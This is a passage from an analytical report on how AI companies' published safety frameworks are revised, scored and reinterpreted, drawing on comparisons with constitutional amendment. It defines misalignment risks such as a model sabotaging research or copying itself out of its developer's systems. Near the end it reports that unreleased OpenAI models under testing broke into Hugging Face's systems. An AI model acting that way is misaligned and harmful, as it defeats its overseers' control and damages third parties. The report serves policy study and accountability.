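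None of these revision duties requires a regulator's consent, so none adds a veto player. They also apply after the company has made its decision. Under the California rule, a company could loosen a commitment, release a model that the old version would have blocked, and publish its reasons four weeks later. Anthropic's clause is stricter on timing because it requires the new text to be public by the day it takes effect.

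The rules on what a framework must contain probably make change harder than the rules on how it is revised. A signatory to the EU Code cannot amend its framework down to nothing and still meet the Code's criteria, so it would need another way to show that it complies with the AI Act. On the scale from 0 to 100, the criteria set a floor under the policy. If the floor is at 30, a chief executive who prefers 20 can lower the policy only to 30. But a policy at 60 can still fall by half, and most of the commitments that outsiders care about may well lie above the floor.

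Companies can often avoid the fine for breaking their frameworks by amending the frameworks first. A company that finds a commitment too burdensome can break it and risk the fine, or it can amend the text and publish a justification. It can choose the less harmful option, so raising the fine will make little difference if amending is easy. The fine may also discourage companies from making precise commitments, since vague ones are hard to violate.

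The fine probably does not cover promises that appear only in a developer's voluntary documents. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California law. Anthropic likewise handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

OpenAI's two documents overlap heavily, and some of their biological and chemical thresholds have almost the same wording. But the Preparedness Framework explicitly requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models OpenAI has deployed externally, and only in some cases those it uses internally. It has no equally explicit rule for models still in training.

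### Whether the duties make change more visible

A duty to disclose could also make change harder, even though it gives nobody a veto. A company that has to explain a change in public may decide that it is not worth the criticism. But this works only if readers can tell what has changed.

Zhu's evidence so far is discouraging, with no sign that the California law's duty to justify changes has made them easier to find. He measured how often a company's own account of a revision failed to identify a material change, counting it as a failure if the account named only the general kind of commitment without saying how it had changed. The failure rate was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 percent for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, and companies may have drafted some of the later ones with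 other readers in mind.

One reason may be that a justification explains why a framework changed without listing what changed. A company can write that it has made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive, and give good reasons, but leave readers to find the dozen commitments that changed. The EU changelog has to cover how the framework changed as well as why, but Zhu argues that a general description would satisfy that too. He proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A *redline*, a marked-up copy showing every difference between two versions, would meet this requirement almost automatically. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

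Changes to Anthropic's legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, are harder to check than changes to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier texts from the hosting site. Readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but cannot compare the versions themselves. Earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy are still on the company's website.

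xAI's framework changed in 44 material ways between December 2025 and June 2026, after the California duty had begun, and Zhu found no account of the revision. This does not establish that xAI broke the law. The duty applies to whichever document serves as a company's framework under the Act, and the Act does not define a material modification. But an outsider who wanted to know what had changed would have had to compare the two versions line by line.

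### Scoring what the frameworks contain

Researchers have also scored the commitments themselves. The most detailed scorecard comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement with each score.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The benchmark is demanding because it draws on older industries that have had decades to develop their methods. But companies could improve a good deal just by adopting each other's practices. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. If one company scores 80 and 0 on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 0 and 80, each averages 40, but a company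 that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 80. For the real frameworks, this combined score is 54 percent, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining best practices | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

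The gap is widest in governance, which covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and who checks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow these arrangements from other industries, whereas the methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed. Few companies have done so. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer is zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, while Cohere, G42 and Microsoft scored 25 percent each for mentioning an adjacent role. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors.

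The other main weakness is the discretion companies keep. Besides the loose wording about pauses, Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Many companies promised to develop protections later instead of specifying them now. Several measured their own risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any one company appearing to fall behind. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be practical while the technology is so uncertain, but they conclude that the frameworks work better for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

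In 2024, Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric with seven broad criteria, including robustness, each graded from A to F, but did not apply it to any framework. Stelling and colleagues object that criteria such as robustness do not specify which practices would satisfy them. Their own scorecard is more specific, but they acknowledge that it records only whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. With letter grades, an expert can record that a commitment is present but inadequate. Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that do well on their criteria to do well on broader rubrics too, but nobody can check this until someone applies both to the same texts.

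Only some of the 65 criteria concern how binding a framework is. These cover the limits on what a company can do once a risk appears, including whether it commits to pause if its safeguards fall short, whether it fixes its protections in advance, who can veto a decision, and whether auditors or the board check compliance. A company that searches more widely for unknown risks, or models them in more detail, may have a better framework without being any more constrained by it.

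A measurable limit on acceptable risk does the most to make a framework binding, because without one the company can usually find that it has met its own standard. Every company scored below 25 percent on setting such a limit. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that OpenAI's framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards mostly do not specify how confident the company has to be that they work.

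Outside review of Anthropic's framework is limited in scope. Anthropic commissions a third-party review of its compliance roughly once a year, but the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. External experts must review a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Anthropic also shares the full reports with at least 200 employees and promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Those employees may be a stronger check than the formal reviewers, because they know more and the company needs to keep them.

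A high score on all these criteria would not show how easily the company could remove the commitments. Stelling and colleagues divide governance into decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency, with no separate heading for the revision procedure. A company could adopt every best practice, score 54 percent, and drop half of those practices at the next board meeting. A measure of how binding a framework is therefore has to combine the strength of its commitments with how hard they are to change.

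The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34 percent is for a version of its policy from before the February 2026 rewrite, and OpenAI has since announced its own rewrite. Zhu recommends that anyone who scores a framework state which version they used and score it again after each revision.

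## What revisions have done to published safety commitments

Some scholars judge how rigid a constitution is by how often it is amended, but the same count for safety frameworks would give equal weight to very different revisions. In February 2025, xAI replaced one draft of its framework with another that materially changed only one commitment. A year later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework changed or added 86 commitments.

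Constitutional amendments are easier to follow than revisions to safety commitments because they usually specify which words they add or remove. Developers normally publish a whole new document, so readers have to find the differences themselves or rely on the developer's account of them. Zhu measured what changed between versions and how much of it the developers' accounts identified.

### Tracing each commitment

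Zhu's collection contains 43 framework versions, including files that a company replaced without changing the version label. It also has nine related documents, such as Anthropic's roadmap, which help show whether a missing commitment was dropped or only moved. Seven developers have at least two labelled versions, giving nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs for his main results. Anthropic published redlines showing every change in five of the other seven.

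For each commitment in the older version, he looked for the passage in the newer one that covers the same subject and recorded whether the developer had retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. A relocated commitment survives only in a related document or in a list of non-binding recommendations. He recorded commitments in the newer version that had no predecessor as added. He coded 710 instances in total, counting a commitment that survived several revisions once for each.

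A change can be material in six ways. Suppose a framework says, "We will have an outside laboratory test every new model for biological risks before release, publish the results, and cancel the release if the model fails." Any one of the following edits would be a material change.

| Dimension | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | every new model | every major new model |
| Threshold or trigger | before release | within a year of release |
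| Responsible actor | an outside laboratory | our safety team |
| Strength | we will | we may |
| Disclosure | publish the results | share the results with regulators |
| Consequence | cancel the release | add safeguards |

Zhu ranks the strength of a commitment's wording on four levels. "Must" and "will" are the strongest, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". Zhu also distinguishes between two kinds of list. If a company promises to test for several risks "including" cyberattacks, dropping cyberattacks is material, because the list defines what the promise covers. But if the company mentions cyberattacks only "for example", dropping them is not material as long as the rule stays the same.

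Some edits strengthen a commitment in one way and weaken it in another. Zhu codes these mixed edits as weakenings and flags them so that others can count them differently.

### The silent revision rate

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision (a changelog, redline, announcement post or some combination) would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. He sorted the changes into three groups.

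One *announced* change appears in Meta's changelog for its version 2, where Meta wrote that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve. Zhu counts this change as *partially announced* because Microsoft mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence" in its changelog. A reader would learn that the timing had changed but not that the discussions could become less frequent.

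A change is *silent* if the developer's account of the revision does not identify it even in general terms. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In version 2.0 it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's 4,710-word account.

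The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways, because people may disagree about whether a partial announcement is good enough:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

The difference between the two rates is the share of changes that the developer partially announced.

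### OpenAI's first revision worked through

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contained 41 commitments by Zhu's count. OpenAI published version 2 in April 2025, with a changelog of twelve numbered items. Here are some of the changes a coder has to deal with.

The Beta tracked persuasion, the ability of a model to change what people believe or do, as one of its four categories of risk. OpenAI disclosed in item 4 of the changelog that it would now handle persuasion outside the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported this change the next day in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI also disclosed, in item 11, the clause that lets it lower its safeguards in response to a competitor.

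In the Beta, OpenAI also promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. Under version 2, it will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Zhu found no mention of this weakening in the changelog or the announcement post, nor of a new footnote on adapted copies of models that have not reached the High level. Under the footnote, such copies will ordinarily need no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe they are significantly more capable.

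Other changes are harder to classify. In item 2, OpenAI wrote that it was removing the risk levels "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational role. But under the Beta, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, whereas version 2 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A reader of item 2 alone would not learn that the deployment rule had changed. In its announcement post, OpenAI described its requirements for sufficiently minimizing risks as "stronger". A coder has to decide whether the new test is looser than the old one, and whether OpenAI's statements together count as announcing the change.

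Zhu found that OpenAI had weakened or removed 30 of the 41 commitments, strengthened two and kept nine without material change. It also added ten, which makes 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of these, partially announced 14 and did not identify the other ten. The rates are therefore

strict: (10 + 14) / 42 ≈ 57 percent

lenient: 10 / 42 ≈ 24 percent.

Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion without counting. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he warned readers not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete.

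Version 2 was not necessarily a worse framework, despite the 30 weakenings. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it "clearly better but underspecified", praising its structure and its greater attention to models that might cause harm on their own during internal use. Zhu's method gives each commitment equal weight, so many small losses can outnumber a few important additions.

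### How much the accounts leave out

The table shows the eight revisions for which Zhu could calculate a rate. A narrative account describes the revision in prose, while an itemised one lists individual changes.

| Revision | Form of account | Length in words | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
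| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | Itemised | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | Itemised | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

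Of the 392 material changes, the developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not identify 118. The 64 percent figure combines the last two groups. In more than half of those cases, the company named the kind of commitment that had changed but didn't say how it had changed, so the figure shouldn't be read as the share of changes that developers concealed.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. If a developer drops a paragraph containing three commitments without mentioning it, Zhu counts three silent changes where someone else might count one. When he grouped the changes by section, and counted a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. The rates by commitment are more useful to someone who relies on one particular commitment, and the rates by section to someone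 deciding which parts of the document to reread.

Long accounts of revisions are not necessarily informative. Anthropic published over 14,000 words about version 3.0, mostly explaining why it had loosened its commitments, yet it fully announced only 28 of the 86 changes. Among the other 58, it removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards and moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document. Google DeepMind's account of its version 3.1 was more informative, at 358 words.

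It is less clear whether itemised changelogs work better than narrative accounts. The pooled strict rate is 61 percent for itemised changelogs and 70 percent for narrative accounts. Zhu compared this gap with the gaps produced by all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions "narrative". In 13 percent of them, the gap was at least as large as the real one, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

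Zhu argues that the number of separate items in an account matters more than its form. Accounts with more items tend to have lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58. But with only eight revisions, the correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.74 to be significant at the 5 percent level. It falls to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of material changes. A changelog with more items may well be more complete, but these data do not establish that.

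Redlines are, almost by definition, the most complete account of a revision. Zhu tested this by tracing Anthropic's policy from version 3.0 to 3.1. He found five material changes among 61 commitments, and the redline marked all five. A reader with just Anthropic's version history and changelog would have missed one of them and learned only the general subject of another.

But a redline doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones. This one marked fifteen passages, six of them for editorial changes such as a new date. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic didn't say whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Readers can cope with fifteen passages, but a redline of version 3.0 would probably have marked most of the document. A list of material changes would be more helpful for a revision of that size.

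xAI published no account of its four revisions, so Zhu assigns them no silent revision rate. They contain 88 material changes, none of which appears in the 64 percent. Counting all of them as unannounced would raise the strict rate for the twelve revisions to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent. This is a weakness of the measure if anyone uses it to rank companies, because a company that explains nothing gets no rate, while one that publishes an incomplete changelog gets a bad one.

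### Whether revisions weaken commitments

Across the twelve revisions, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments, well over half of those Zhu traced. They weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these, or 75 percent. Weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions. The share stays between 67 and 78 percent when any one developer is left out, so no single company accounts for the result.

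The rule for mixed changes affects this figure somewhat. Zhu flagged 54 changes as mixed, and without them the share of weakenings is 70 percent. If every mixed change counted as a strengthening instead, the share would still be about 58 percent.

A more important limitation is that the 75 percent figure covers only existing commitments. The developers also added 173 new ones, including 57 in Meta's version 2. Most additions probably make a framework more demanding, though some give the company more freedom, such as a new clause allowing it to take competitors' risks into account. When additions are included, weakenings make up about 48 percent of all material changes. Developers mostly loosened their existing promises, but the record doesn't show that the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

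One of Zhu's main examples is the threshold that Google DeepMind's framework sets for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached this threshold if it could accelerate AI development, or already had, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 changed the quoted wording to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In its announcement, Google DeepMind described its thresholds as "sharpened". Zhu counts this as a partial announcement because it did not mention that this threshold had become less precise.

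Google DeepMind's other changes to the threshold may matter more than the removal of "2x". That figure followed "e.g.", and under Zhu's own rules an example can be removed without a material change if the rule stays the same. Google DeepMind also removed the fixed baseline of 2020 to 2024. As AI research gets faster, "historical rates" may come to include years when progress was already fast, which would make the threshold harder to reach. The older wording also covered a model that "can" accelerate development, while the newer wording covers only a model that "has been used" to do so, and a company that waits for that evidence will recognise the danger later.

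Zhu also found that developers were less likely to fully announce weakenings than strengthenings. The strict rate was 70 percent for weakenings and 52 percent for strengthenings.

| Kind of change | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 30% | 37% | 33% | 187 |
| Strengthened | 48% | 22% | 30% | 54 |
| Added | 38% | 35% | 27% | 151 |

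Developers failed to mention weakenings and strengthenings about equally often. On the lenient reading, the rates were 33 and 30 percent, a difference far from statistically significant. But when developers did mention a change, they were more likely to describe it vaguely if it was a weakening.

Google DeepMind accounts for most of the difference on the strict reading. In its two revisions, it fully announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings but none of its 23 weakenings. Without Google DeepMind, 65 percent of weakenings and 59 percent of strengthenings were fully announced. Zhu notes that the gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, which is some evidence of a wider pattern. But in several of those revisions the gap rests on only two to four strengthenings, and in Anthropic's version 3.0 it is only two percentage points (77 percent against 75).

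Zhu uses the gap to choose between two explanations from sociology. Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster described how specialisation can prevent anyone in an organisation from seeing the whole picture. The people who write a changelog know about the changes they intended but may not notice the rest. Their accounts would then be incomplete, but would be no more likely to omit weakenings than other changes. Other sociologists have argued that organisations present outsiders with a formal structure that differs from what they do. Such an organisation would describe its new safeguards clearly and say less about the ones it had loosened.

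Zhu thinks the gap fits the second explanation, though he does not infer that anyone meant to mislead. His view seems too strong for the industry as a whole, since so much of the gap comes from one company. Vaughan's explanation is enough to account for most of the silence at the other companies.

### Files replaced under the same label

The counts so far exclude the nine files that developers replaced but kept under the old label. Most of the edits in those files were harmless. For example, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft fixed words that had displayed incorrectly.

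Zhu describes two of the replacements as material, but he lists both material changes under the same file, Meta's version 1.1 from February 2025. By late March, Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models the framework covered, so it no longer covered a model that equalled the most capable existing ones without surpassing them. Meta also changed the condition under which it would not release a model from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". The replacement file kept the version number 1.1, and Zhu found no account of the replacement.

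Two people could therefore quote Meta's version 1.1 accurately and disagree about which models it covered. Citing a version number is not always enough, although one material replacement in nine is not evidence of a widespread practice. Zhu published a digital fingerprint of each file he collected. Any edit to a file changes its fingerprint, so others can check whether they have the same text. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, keeps a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced edits.

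### How reliable the coding is

Zhu is the study's only author, and no other person coded the changes. A Claude model first coded all 710 instances, following his written rules and quoting both versions each time. He then reviewed 244 individually, including every material change on which the model had low confidence. He accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one.

He tested the coding by having the same model repeat it three times without seeing the earlier codes. The runs agreed closely with one another but less well with his codes, mainly because they used the "partially announced" category more often. He re-examined all 249 disputed instances, had new copies of the model code them without seeing his decisions, and then reviewed the remaining disagreements.

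These checks hardly changed the strict rate, which fell from 67 to 64 percent. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent because many changes the coder had considered silent were at least vaguely mentioned in the account. The 30 percent figure may be more accurate, but it is not very reliable, because the rate changed so much when the coder reread the material.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty instances. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The models' agreement with Zhu was above 0.9 on whether a change was material and which way it went, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced it. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

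Nearly all these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, the distinction that determines the strict rate. They partly cancelled out, so the overall rate is more dependable than the code for any single change. The two models' codes gave strict rates of 52 and 55 percent in the sample, compared with 58 percent under Zhu's codes. They also gave somewhat smaller shares of weakenings, 78 and 77 percent compared with Zhu's 85 percent.

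All the coders were Claude models using rules that Zhu had written and revised after the first pass. If the rules are flawed, or the models tend to misread the same phrases, the coders could agree with one another and still be wrong. Anthropic makes Claude and also wrote several of the frameworks in the study, so repeating the work with another company's model would be useful. Coding by people who don't know what Zhu expected to find would be a better test, and he has published the materials they would need.

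The rates would be hard to judge even if the coding were perfect, because nobody has calculated them for another industry. Banks or airlines might leave out just as much when they summarise changes to their policies, so two-thirds may be normal even though it sounds high.

### SaferAI's comparison of two revisions

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them for SaferAI. The researchers compared the old and new texts and noted which of their scores fell. The table gives some of their examples. Red teams are testers who try to get around a model's safeguards.

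| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Score that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | External red teams will test its safeguards | It "may" give them unredacted copies of its publications | Outside verification of safeguards |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" law enforcement | Escalation procedures |
| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Monitoring of safeguards |
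| Google DeepMind | Three named councils have a role in governance | An "appropriate governance function" has that role | Advice and challenge |

A safety case is a company's written argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to use. In each row, the revised framework still covers the subject but gives the company more choice about what to do. A reviewer who checked only whether the framework still mentioned law enforcement or safety cases would miss the change.

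Stelling and colleagues chose examples in which a commitment had become weaker or less specific, so their tables don't show the balance of changes. Zhu traced the same two revisions in full. He found 17 weakenings, ten strengthenings and seven additions in xAI's revision, and 17 weakenings, seven strengthenings and eight additions in Google DeepMind's. The two studies agree that weakenings were more common than strengthenings, but Zhu used several of the SaferAI examples to calibrate his coding, so his findings are not fully independent.

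SaferAI's scores measure whether a change matters under an outside standard of risk management, which Zhu's counts cannot do. But the scores apply only to the published text. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could simplify its public document while tightening its internal procedures. Google DeepMind's lower score for monitoring therefore does not show that the company now monitors its safeguards less carefully.

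## How a rule changes while its text stays the same

In 1973 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects a right to abortion, and in 2022 it overturned that ruling. Neither ruling changed the text. The United States scores the same on an index of amendment procedures before and after both rulings, and neither counts towards its amendment rate. Zhu's comparison of framework versions would also miss this kind of change, because it can detect only edits. Some legal scholars think reinterpretation matters so much that neither the amendment procedure nor the amendment record can measure how rigid a constitution is.

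### Difficulty that is not in the text

Richard Albert argues in his chapter *Measuring Amendment Difficulty* that rankings based on written amendment rules all omit unwritten sources of difficulty. These include amendment culture, popular reverence for the constitution, changing political conditions, and changes that politicians make to the amendment rule without editing its text.

*The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* uses the United States to show how much political conditions can affect the difficulty of amendment. About a century ago, Americans ratified four amendments in less than a decade, and some observers worried that the Constitution had become as easy to amend as an ordinary statute. Members of Congress proposed amending Article V to make the procedure harder. The required majorities are the same today, yet Albert considers any amendment practically impossible because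 the parties are too divided to form those majorities. He calls this "constructive unamendability".

Albert also divides the Constitution's life into thirds and counts 15 amendments in the first, seven in the second and five in the third. But ten of the first 15 are the Bill of Rights, and without them the counts are five, seven and five, so the decline is less clear. The years since 1971 are better evidence for his view, because the only amendment added in that time was one Congress had proposed in 1789.

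A low amendment rate may also keep itself low. Albert cites the legal scholar Vicki Jackson, who suggested that believing amendment is impossible can be self-fulfilling. After decades without amendments, people come to expect change from judges, major statutes and presidential practice, and put their effort there instead.

Canada is Albert's example of a country that has become averse to amendment. Two large reform packages failed there, the Meech Lake Accord in 1990 and the Charlottetown Accord in 1992, and he calls the result amendment fatigue. Canadian politicians have also made the amendment procedure harder without changing its text. The constitution's general procedure requires the consent of the federal parliament and of seven of the ten provinces, with at least half the population. In 1996, parliament passed an ordinary law that stops federal ministers from proposing most such amendments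 unless Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia and enough of the Atlantic and Prairie provinces have already agreed. The law gives the three named provinces new vetoes, which a coder who read only the constitution would miss.

A careful coder could add the 1996 law to an index, but attitudes are harder to code. Albert says that the United States, unlike Canada, has no aversion to constitutional reform. Yet he also calls reverence for the Constitution an extraordinarily powerful obstacle to amending it, and cites research showing that Americans who revere it are less likely to support amendments. Two coders who read his essay could easily classify the American attitude differently. He has good reason to call the rankings incomplete, but he does not offer a way to fill the gaps.

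### Courts that update the text

David Strauss, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Irrelevance of Constitutional Amendments* (2001) that formal amendments have made little difference to American constitutional law since the country's early decades. Judges have developed most of that law case by case. In his view, an amendment usually passes only after opinion has changed, and it then confirms a change in the law that would have happened without it.

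Child labour is one of his examples. The Supreme Court struck down a federal law against it in 1918. Congress proposed an amendment in 1924 that would have allowed such laws, but too few states ratified it. In 1941 the Court overruled its earlier decision and upheld a new federal law, so Congress got the power without the amendment. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex, passed Congress in 1972, but again too few states ratified it. From the 1970s, though, the Court struck down many laws that treated men and women differently. Bruce Ackerman, another legal scholar, goes further. He regards some episodes of this kind, such as the Court's acceptance of Roosevelt's New Deal laws in the 1930s, as equivalent to amendments.

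Tsebelis objects to calling judicial interpretations amendments. A later court can reverse an interpretation, as the abortion rulings show, whereas an amendment stays until another one repeals it. He adds that if there were an easier route than Article V, nobody would have used Article V, and supporters of the Equal Rights Amendment would not have spent years failing to win over the states. This is a good argument against treating the two routes as interchangeable. It is a weaker argument against Strauss, because an amendment's supporters can bring cases but can't make judges rule their way.

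Courts also cannot update everything. Dixon and Holden point out that specific rules often become outdated, yet courts in most countries do not reinterpret them. No American judge is likely to find that a 30-year-old may be president, since the Constitution sets the minimum age at 35. "Equal protection of the laws" gives judges much more room for interpretation. Informal change will therefore occur mostly in the vague parts of a text, and a measure that treats all clauses alike will overstate how secure those parts are.

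### Why strict amendment rules help courts

Tsebelis also argues that amendment rules affect how independent judges can be. If politicians can easily amend the constitution, they can overrule any interpretation they dislike, and judges who want their rulings to last have to anticipate this. Judges are safer from being overruled when amendment is hard.

His concept of the core shows how this works. In the example of an assembly spread evenly from 0 to 100, suppose a court decides where the existing text falls on that line. If a simple majority can amend the text, the assembly can reverse any ruling except one at 50. Under a two-thirds rule, the core runs from 33 to 67, and the assembly cannot reverse a ruling anywhere in that range.

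Judges might not use this freedom, either because they agree with the politicians or because they prefer to defer to them. Tsebelis therefore expects judicial independence to be low where amendment is easy, and to vary considerably between countries where it is hard. He cannot directly test how judges' own views affect their independence, because in most countries nobody can measure those views.

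If he is right, a stricter amendment rule reduces change by amendment and leaves more room for change by judicial interpretation. A country that raised its threshold from a half to two-thirds would look more rigid on every index and would probably amend its constitution less often, but its constitutional law might change just as much as before, with judges now deciding the changes.

Safety frameworks are at the flexible end of this scale. If a California court ruled that a developer had misread its own framework, the developer might have to pay a fine for past violations, but it could amend the clause the next month, so the court's reading would not bind it for long. So far, developers have done nearly all the interpreting themselves, and the people who interpret a framework are mostly the people who can amend it. They still have a reason to stretch the text instead of rewriting it, because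 a rewrite attracts attention and the law or the framework itself usually requires the company to publish it. Few such duties apply to a decision about what an existing clause means.

### Reading a clause narrowly

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires security controls, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. Misalignment here means the model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

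In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording on safeguards against misalignment was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

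The Midas Project, the watchdog that logs edits to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California's SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

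Both sides can cite the text. In the framework's table of requirements, the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" do appear in the entry for High cyber capability, but they are in the column that describes the risk. The column of required safeguards has no such condition. A second table requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. OpenAI could answer that this requirement is in the row for long-range autonomy and applies only to models with that capability. The Midas Project's reading is more natural, since a reader would expect a condition on a safeguard to be next to the safeguard, but OpenAI's is not absurd.

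The interpretation mattered because OpenAI probably could not have met the requirement otherwise. It monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would be inadequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The system card gives mixed evidence about this autonomy. OpenAI's own cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government institute saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in a multi-stage planning test run by Irregular, an outside security company.

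OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but for long-range autonomy it accepted substitute tests and expert judgement as enough to conclude that the ability was absent. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy too, it might well have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the rule.

It is harder to say whether the rule changed. No earlier model had triggered the clause, so OpenAI had no established practice to depart from, and it says it was only clarifying what it had always meant. Outsiders would have more reason to believe this if the company had published the clarification before one of its models triggered the clause.

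### Deciding that a threshold is not met

A developer can also keep a clause's meaning the same and find that a model does not meet it. OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High in cybersecurity because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI tests consistency with CVE-Bench, in which models try to find and exploit flaws in web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent, and its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 90 percent. If each model attempted the same 34 challenges three times, the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance.

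The judgement may still have been right. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership considered other evidence, and the newer model did much better on a test of complete attacks on simulated networks. But OpenAI's explanation includes no pass marks, so an outsider cannot tell how close the earlier model came to reaching them.

A more serious dispute followed an attack in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models undergoing testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representatives of Encode and the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's specific questions.

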